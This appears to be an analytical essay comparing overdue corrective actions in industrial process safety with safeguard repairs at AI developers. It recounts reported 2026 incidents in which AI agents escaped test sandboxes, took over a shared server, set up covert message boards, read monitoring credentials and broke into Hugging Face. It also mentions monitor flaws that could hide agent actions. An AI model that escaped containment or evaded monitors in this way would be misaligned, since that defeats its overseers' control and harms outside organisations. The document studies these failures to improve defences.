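Some small releases share causes with disasters. The blowdown drum at Texas City had released flammable material in several serious incidents before the explosion, so a study that counted those releases would have been counting near-disasters.

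A low number of leaks doesn't always mean a low risk of a major accident. The type of corrosion that destroyed Chevron's pipe at Richmond tends to make pipes burst without leaking first, so a low leak count would not have shown that the pipe was safe. On the Norwegian shelf, most leaks happened while people were working on the equipment. A site could prevent these leaks by checking its work more carefully, but that would not fix any valves that had jammed for lack of testing.

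National figures for Britain also suggest that major accidents and dangerous occurrences can follow different trends. In a table that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce, major accidents at these sites fell from ten in 1999/2000 to one in 2003/04, while dangerous occurrences fell only from 177 to 152. If major accidents had fallen in proportion to dangerous occurrences, there would have been about nine in the last year. This is weak evidence, because there were so few major accidents that chance could explain much of the fall.

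Events in the middle of the range pose a similar problem. US sites reported 1,970 accidents to the EPA over five years in the 1990s, and 32 workers died in them. The average accident did about $0.5 million of damage on site, but one did $219 million, more than a fifth of the total. Researchers who studied what these accidents had in common would learn mainly about the less damaging ones.

### Injury records at 1,086 chemical facilities

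Many companies have used injuries as an even more convenient proxy for major accidents. The average US site in the EPA programme had about three reportable injuries or illnesses a year, so managers could track the trend from year to year. Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that injuries were a good guide to major accidents. Often only one barrier, such as training or an easily bypassed guard, protects a worker from an ordinary injury. A major accident generally requires several barriers to fail, and they can deteriorate slowly without affecting production. They noted, though, that nobody seemed to have tested this view against data.

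Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, matched two government databases to compare the injuries and illnesses that 1,086 US facilities reported to OSHA in 1996–2000 with the accidents they reported to EPA for the same years. They defined a serious accident as one that killed someone, did at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors. Only 53 of the facilities had one.

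Those 53 facilities had fewer everyday injuries than the rest, with 2.6 a year per 100 full-time workers compared with 3.5. The mix of industries probably explains the difference. Petrochemical plants injure fewer workers than poultry plants but hold larger amounts of dangerous chemicals.

To compare facilities more fairly, Elliott and colleagues gave each one a hazard score. For each dangerous chemical, they calculated how many times the EPA reporting threshold would have to double to equal the largest amount the facility stored, and added the results. A facility that stored one chemical at four times the threshold scored 2. After adjusting for this score, they found no statistically significant connection between injury rates and serious accidents.

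Facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone. But if injury rates made no difference, a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

The study is good evidence that a low injury rate does not prove a chemical plant is safe from explosions, but weaker evidence that injury rates and serious accidents are unrelated. If a fifth of the facilities had high injury rates, the sample-size formula suggests that 53 serious accidents were enough to reliably detect a risk ratio of about 2.6 or more. The study could easily have missed a true ratio of 2.

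Injuries are a poorer stand-in for major accidents than small releases are, because most injuries come from different hazards than explosions do. A study of overdue actions could use small releases instead, preferably from the same equipment that the actions concern. Such a study still would not show whether the result holds for disasters.

### When a weak forecast is good enough to act on

A manager at a flagged site can be almost sure no major accident will happen this year and still have good reason to clear the overdue work. The forecast depends only on how likely an accident is, but the decision to do the work also depends on how much harm an accident would do, what the work costs and how much it reduces the risk.

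Suppose a major accident costs $100 million and clearing the overdue work costs $50,000 per site, both invented figures. The explosions at Pasadena, Texas, in 1989 and Longford, Australia, in 1998 each cost more than $1 billion, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, but most accidents that the EU counts as major are probably much cheaper. If the overdue work causes all of the extra risk, clearing it lowers a flagged site's yearly risk from three in 1,000 to one in 1,000. For $50,000 of work, that saves an average of $200,000 a year (0.002 × $100 million).

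Across the 2,000 flagged sites, the companies would spend $100 million and prevent four accidents, saving $400 million. At the other 1,996 sites, the work would make no visible difference. The managers there might conclude they had wasted their money, even though paying for the work was the right decision given what they knew.

Whether clearing the list saves the companies money depends on how much of the extra risk comes from the overdue work itself. If a quarter of it does, the companies just break even in the first year. If nearly all of it comes from staff shortages, they lose money and would do better to hire technicians.

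Shutting a plant because it is on the flagged list is much harder to justify. EIA puts total US refining capacity at 18.2 million barrels a day, an average of about 140,000 per refinery. If an average refinery loses $10 for every barrel it doesn't process, a 30-day shutdown costs $42 million. A flagged site's risk over one month is about 0.025 per cent, so the shutdown avoids an expected loss of $25,000 if an accident would cost $100 million, or $250,000 if it would cost $1 billion. The shutdown would pay for itself only if the chance of a $1 billion accident that month were more than 4 per cent, about 170 times the risk at a flagged site.

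This comparison leaves out deaths and injuries, which are a reason to act at a lower risk than the money alone would justify. It also leaves out the danger of stopping and restarting the plant; the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Even so, an expensive precaution needs much stronger evidence than a cheap one.

The Seveso Directive requires European regulators to stop a site from operating when the company's precautions are seriously deficient, for instance because it has seriously failed to take the actions that an inspection report called for. From 2019 to 2022, nine countries used this power against 67 sites, or 0.6 per cent of the EU total. An indicator that flagged 20 per cent of sites would have picked out about 2,200. An inspector who orders a shutdown knows what work is missing and what could happen without it, which nobody can learn from a count of overdue actions.

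Inspecting the site is a more sensible response to a high count. If a regulator can visit 2,000 of the 10,000 sites and picks them at random, it will visit an average of 2.8 of the 14 that are about to have an accident. If it picks the flagged sites instead, it will visit six. Even a weak forecast therefore improves on random selection, but the regulator should keep some visits for the unflagged sites, where the other eight accidents will happen.

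A manager may not need a forecast to decide on an individual repair. In the earlier example of a vessel with one relief valve, running the test a year late added two in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a burst. If a burst costs $100 million, testing on time is worth about $200,000, far more than a valve test is likely to cost. The calculation uses the valve's failure rate and how often the pressure rises, so it would hold even if a study of every refinery found no connection between overdue lists and accidents.

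Hopkins argues in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that some warning signs are too unusual to give a meaningful rate, so they are no use as indicators, but companies should still look for them and respond. Before the Longford explosion, equipment at Esso's gas plant became abnormally cold. Esso should have treated this as a warning, and it could have investigated the cause without a rate.

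## What the evidence means for AI developers

AI developers also find weaknesses in their safeguards and assign people to fix them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies then published what they were changing. Few of the promised fixes have public due dates, so nobody outside the companies can count how many are overdue or test whether the count predicts anything.

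### OpenAI's repairs before and after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, with each model issuing its own commands to work through a long task. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but could fetch software from a shared server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents took control of this server in late June. On 5 and 6 July, after the server had crashed, engineers rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

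The repair seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just under 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet through the server. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff connected the agents' activity to the break-in.

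OpenAI had dealt with the known flaw within about a day of finding it, so the flaw would not have been on an overdue list on 7 July. The action was also more complete than the one at Geismar, but it covered only the routes engineers knew about, and the danger could come from any route.

OpenAI had done less in response to earlier signals. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the server as a message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

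The technical report's plan has four parts: securing the research systems, monitoring what models write as they reason, training models to behave as intended, and responding to incidents. None of the items has a due date. Several listed under "Changes made" were still in progress, including a tool for halting every evaluation of a given type. The plan does set time limits for responding to alerts. If on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

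In August OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many other research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had written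 in August that technical controls kept high-risk work off the internet, but such a statement is weak evidence until someone has tested the controls by attacking them.

One flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, programmers had fixed the root cause in Brotli's source code in February, without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Anyone tracking the repair in the source code would have marked it complete while systems using Brotli were still vulnerable.

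### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out a month after the company disclosed its own incidents. In three of them, Claude models had reached real systems because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. The post gives a clearer status for each action than OpenAI's plan does. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity tests with new safeguards. It had also restarted most of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Some high-risk practice environments were still closed pending manual review, and others pending an improved monitor, but Anthropic gave no dates for either.

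Anthropic had already overhauled these environments in the spring. It froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. Warnings dismissed this way don't become overdue actions, just as the corroding pipe stayed off Chevron's overdue list because planners had rejected the work.

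Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the nearest thing to a public register. It belongs to version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. The roadmap has dated goals and a log of changes. Most of the goals are new projects rather than corrective actions in the strict sense, but Anthropic records when it finishes, postpones or drops them. The table combines some of these goals with repairs from the two companies' incident reports.

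| Action | Public due date | Latest detailed status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a tool to halt all evaluations of one type | None | In development, August |
| OpenAI: severity levels that trigger escalation | None | In development, August |
| Anthropic: manual review of closed training environments | None | Unfinished, 31 August |
| Anthropic: stricter rules for dismissing warnings | None | In progress, 31 August |
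| Anthropic: first phase of two experimental security projects | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", 19 October |
| Anthropic: automated testing that beats its human bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Complete, 19 October |
| Anthropic: central records and AI monitoring of its critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open, 19 October |
| Anthropic: a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, 19 October |

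The security projects are a good example of a recorded deferral. On 5 May, Anthropic moved their deadline by 138 days, from 15 May to 30 September, and explained that it was putting the staff on other security work that would do more good. Anyone who reads the log can see both dates and judge the reason. The entry of 19 October is harder to judge. Anthropic had built a prototype of a highly secure research environment but did not focus on the matching physical security. It considers the goal broadly achieved, but the public entry does not show whether the work was finished by 30 September.

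Anthropic's completed goal on automated testing came with a result that outsiders can at least understand and that is much more informative than the word "complete". Anthropic had given people and an automated system the same task of getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

Anthropic also retired a goal about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles. The company had done most of the work, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. A retired goal can no longer become overdue, so a reader has to check the log as well as the list of current goals.

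Anthropic's largest open goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. But Anthropic also writes that security depends on the weakest link, and completing 45 of 50 improvements would meet the goal even if one of the other five was the one that fixed the weakest link.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public version of Anthropic's roadmap omits details that could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The full text is available to Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. OpenAI's technical report has no list of open actions with owners, deadlines and deferrals. Both companies may keep such lists internally.

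Outside checks have filled only part of the gap. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

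The companies did not know about some faults either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes safeguards that did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No register could have listed a repair for the gap during most of that time.

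Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for further details of the Hugging Face incident, CyberScoop reported. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

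### Indicators, safety cases and legal duties

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers pair key risk indicators, which track how dangerous a model could be, with key control indicators, which track how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator passes a threshold, the matching control indicator must pass one too. This differs from HSE's dual assurance, in which both indicators describe the same safeguard.

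Suppose a model escapes from a test sandbox in more than 1 per cent of attempts. The developer could then require monitoring to catch at least 99 per cent of escapes before training continues. If a late repair has reduced the catch rate to 90 per cent, training stops. The developer doesn't need to know how many days late the repair is, because it measures the effect on the safeguard directly. Hopkins would prefer this for the same reason that he prefers counting failed valves to counting late tests.

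Another proposal is that AI developers adopt safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use them for decisions such as whether to release a model, partly because writing out the argument helps people find its weak points.

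A safety case is out of date as soon as one of its assumptions fails. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) therefore propose "dynamic" safety cases, which developers would connect to safety measurements and revise when those measurements change. An open corrective action would then mean that part of the safety case has lost support. For example, if a safety case relies on the claim that agents cannot reach the internet unnoticed, a fault in the monitor weakens the support for that claim, whether or not the repair is overdue. OpenAI's repair in July restored support for a narrower claim, that agents could not use the routes already known.

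Neither proposal has a record of preventing accidents. Both are sensible ways to connect known faults with decisions, and they rest on the same kind of engineering argument as HSE's guide.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including the cause and their response. They also agree to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks and to plan remedies where they have not. Neither commitment results in a public list of overdue corrective actions.

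It also matters which models a duty to follow up covers. OpenAI's framework for complying with the AI Act and a California law applies to models the company has released. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when models get around human oversight. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it.

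Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, and whether they improve follow-up will depend on what the auditors do with earlier findings. BP's audits kept finding the same problems because nobody checked the repairs between audits. An auditor of an AI developer could avoid this by taking a sample of corrective actions marked as closed and trying to reproduce the original faults.

### How AI safeguards differ from relief valves

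Engineers can estimate a relief valve's failure rate because thousands of similar valves have been in service for decades. A sandbox has no stable failure rate, because the agents that attack it change with every new model and may get better at attacking it during a single training run. OpenAI found that its research model probed systems outside its task more often as training went on, because the training sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

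Replacing a thin pipe removes the danger, but fixing a faulty training environment may not, because a model that has learned to exploit it keeps the habit. In February, Anthropic noticed such habits in a model called Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training to remove them. OpenAI trained its research model while agents still had their message board and a way onto the internet. When engineers cut off both in July, agents running that model built another message board within days. Developers who fix such a fault a week late may also have to retrain the model for a week.

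Calendar time is a poor basis for AI developers' deadlines. A fault in a sandbox matters only when agents are running there, and matters more with a stronger model, whereas a corroding pipe gets thinner every day even if its use doesn't change. "Before the next training run that uses tools" is therefore a better deadline than "within 90 days". Washington State similarly requires some repairs to happen at the next planned shutdown.

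Repairs to AI safeguards are also less certain than repairs to industrial equipment. In 2025 British government testers gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI fixed some by changing its products, and others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers (models that detect forbidden content). A welder can check a new section of pipe against a drawing, but a retrained classifier may stop one attack and miss a slightly different one, so the developer has to test it against both.

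The second difference is sample size. Europe has more than 11,000 hazardous sites, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Even if six developers each had one serious incident a year, it would take almost seven years to collect the roughly 41 events needed to detect a threefold difference in risk. By then, both the models and the safeguards would have changed many times.

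AI developers can deliberately recreate a fault and observe its effects, an experiment that would be too dangerous at a refinery. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments and compared it with the same model before that training. In simulated tests, the retrained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the original did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for its safeguards. In early experiments, the tools and instructions from one of its released products reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate.

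These experiments test whether fixing the fault prevents the harm, a causal claim that hardly anyone has been able to test at industrial plants. But a simulated break-in may have different causes from a real disaster, and Anthropic collected 80 bad environments in one place, many more than a normal run should contain.

The third difference is how independent the safeguards are of each other. Hauge and colleagues found that 11 to 20 per cent of industrial equipment failures had a shared cause. Nobody has published an estimate for AI safeguards, but there are reasons to expect a higher share. One team may write the sandbox, the monitor and the tests for both. On 19 July, a weakness in containment at OpenAI also put monitoring at risk when agents inside the company's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

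A second safeguard is much less useful when the same cause can make both fail, as with a pair of relief valves. OpenAI's plan includes two separate layers of network isolation for this reason.

| Industrial finding | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault needs a prompt repair or a temporary precaution | Yes | The argument depends on what the fault could do, not on accident rates |
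| An overdue count misses deferred, rejected and wrongly closed work | Yes | Anthropic postponed a goal, and its reviewers dismissed correct warnings |
| Sites that look harder have longer lists | Yes | Anthropic's review in the spring flagged more than 10% of its environments |
| Testing and repair can cause incidents | Yes | The Hugging Face attack happened during a safety test |
| Running a yearly valve test a year late doubles the average chance of failure | No | AI safeguards have no stable failure rate |
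| Sites with more undone repairs have more incidents | Unknown | The industrial evidence is weak and mostly concerns small incidents |

Regular testing is still useful without a failure rate. If Anthropic had sent a harmless test message through every type of chat once a month, it would probably have found the missing safeguards on contractor chats within a month instead of 11.

### Eight open actions

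In an invented example, a developer plans to start a training run tomorrow in which agents will use software tools for days at a time. Its register lists eight open corrective actions, and its rule allows a run to start if no more than five are overdue.

| Action | Days since assigned | Deadline | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete missing staff training records | 210 | 120 days late | Record-keeping |
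| Convert old test reports to the new format | 180 | 90 days late | Record-keeping |
| Repair broken links in the staff handbook | 150 | 60 days late | Record-keeping |
| Fix faulty tasks in a training environment that this run won't use | 90 | Not yet due | Later runs |
| Build a command that stops every run of one type | 45 | Deferred by 60 days | Shutdown |
| Restore monitoring for one group of agents | 20 | 6 days late | Detection |
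| Close a route from the sandbox to the internet | 12 | Due in 2 days | Containment |
| Shorten the form for customer complaints | 10 | Not yet due | Customer service |

The raw count of overdue actions is four, which is within the limit, so the run starts. Three of the four concern record-keeping, so the record-keeping team gets extra help.

The same three actions come first when the actions are ranked by age. The managers might tell the team to clear them by the end of the month, and the run would start as planned.

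The run should wait if the developer judges the open actions **by the safeguard affected**. An agent that finds the open route can reach the internet. Nobody will notice if the agent is in the group without monitoring, and if somebody does notice, there is no quick way to stop it. Only one of the three actions needed to fix these gaps is overdue, and none is among the four oldest, but together the gaps weaken every defence against the same accident.

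Suppose, as a rough illustration, that containment, detection and shutdown each fail one time in ten when in working order, and one time in two when they have a recorded fault that hasn't been fixed. Serious harm outside the company requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 when all three are in working order and 1 in 8 when all three have unfixed faults.

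| Work completed before the run starts | Chance that an escape attempt gets past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| The three oldest actions | 12.5% |
| Monitoring | 2.5% |
| Monitoring and the internet route | 0.5% |
| Monitoring, the internet route and the stop command | 0.1% |

Clearing the three oldest actions would reduce the overdue count from four to one without reducing the danger. If monitoring and the internet route take a week to fix and the stop command takes two months, the managers could delay the run by a week and keep an engineer on duty who can shut the machines down by hand until the command is ready. They could also start tomorrow with tasks that need no tools.

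The calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. If the same team built them all, the true chance after the repairs is probably higher than the one in the table, which is a reason to test them together.

### Uses that the evidence supports

A developer can attach a condition to each critical action, such as "no run in which agents use tools until this route is closed and tested". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists many companies' commitments to halt development or deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. A condition on a repair applies the same principle to a safeguard that has stopped working. Anthropic set such a condition when it kept faulty environments out of training until they passed a new review.

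The condition for restarting should depend on a test of the safeguard, because finishing the planned work isn't enough. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests the day after finishing repairs, and agents found another route past its defences within about a day. A supervised trial of two or three days, with no real internet connection behind the server, might well have exposed this flaw first, since ordinary test runs exposed it so quickly. In the autumn, OpenAI spent part of an 11-day pause attacking its own defences and found several routes that it could close before training resumed.

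How long such a trial should last depends on how many real runs will follow. The three failed attempts on 6 July were weak evidence, because a route that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. After 300 failed attempts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the success rate, but a developer that then carries out 5,000 runs could still have 50 escapes. Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the attempts are independent, and OpenAI's agents passed on what they had learned.

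Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have each model try to escape before an evaluation begins, ideally in a second sandbox and without internet access. The test itself could cause an accident, so the second sandbox is a precaution, like draining a section of pipe before removing a valve. Since its incidents, Anthropic has also added a test that recreates the conditions behind them, a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Developers can use a test like that to check a repair to a model's behaviour.

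The team that did the corrective work should not be the one that checks it. This matters most for faults that outsiders found, because those outsiders already know how to reproduce them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could test OpenAI's patches much faster than they found the flaws.

Deferrals need their own record, with the original date, the new date, the reason and the interim precaution. Anthropic's log has the first three. A manager who approves a deferral should also have to state which runs may go ahead without the repair. In the invented register, that requirement would have forced somebody to consider what could happen if agents ran for a week without a stop command.

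Developers should also look for several weakened safeguards against the same accident. To do this, they need a list of possible accidents as well as a list of actions. For each accident, such as an agent breaking into another company or a thief copying a model, the developer would note which safeguards protect against it and which of those have open actions, deferred or not. Two open actions that affect the same accident deserve more attention than ten spread across different accidents. Developers can do this without a risk ratio or data from other companies.

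Somebody should regularly reread the warnings that staff dismissed and the alerts that led to no action. If reviewers dismissed 200 warnings in a month, a second person could recheck 20. If four of those were correct, the total among all 200 would probably be about 40, although it could easily be 15 or 80.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to delaying a training run is the cost, since expensive computers sit idle and a competitor may get ahead. Suppose the one-week delay in the example costs $20 million. It lowers the chance of harm from a single escape attempt by 12 percentage points, so with one attempt, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about $167 million. With ten attempts, the delay lowers the chance that at least one gets past all the defences from 74 to 5 per cent, and it is worthwhile for any harm above $29 million. Agents may make many attempts during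 a long run, which favours delay.

The objection applies more strongly to rules that stop work based on the total number of overdue actions. A developer that paused every run whenever it had more than five would often stop over late paperwork. Rules tied to a few critical repairs cause less delay, and the developer can usually continue work that doesn't rely on the broken safeguard. Competition is a harder problem, since a company that waits gets no compensation from a rival that doesn't. Anthropic says it wants a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, but no single company can provide that.

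A second worry is that a register with no open actions could persuade managers that a system is safe when nobody has looked hard enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a flaw that was on nobody's list, and the missing safeguards on Anthropic's contractor chats went unnoticed for 11 months. A developer should therefore never treat an empty register as permission to proceed. It should also require a recent attempt to break the safeguards, and track how its known faults were found. If outsiders or accidents reveal most of them, its own inspections are missing too much, and a short list of open actions does not show that the system is safe.

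If an open action can hold up a run, the people responsible also have a stronger reason to declare it finished without finishing the work, reclassify it as minor or retire the goal. Independent tests make false closures harder and a public log makes retired goals visible, but the pressure remains because the testers usually work for the same company and also want the run to start. To deter managers from closing actions early, a developer could ask an outside group to retest a random sample of closed critical actions every few months and publish the share that failed.

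Publishing the full register would be unwise because a list of open security holes would help attackers. Regulators and evaluators could still see all of it under confidentiality rules, and the public could see the number of critical actions for each type of safeguard, how many the company had deferred, and whether outsiders had confirmed the repairs.
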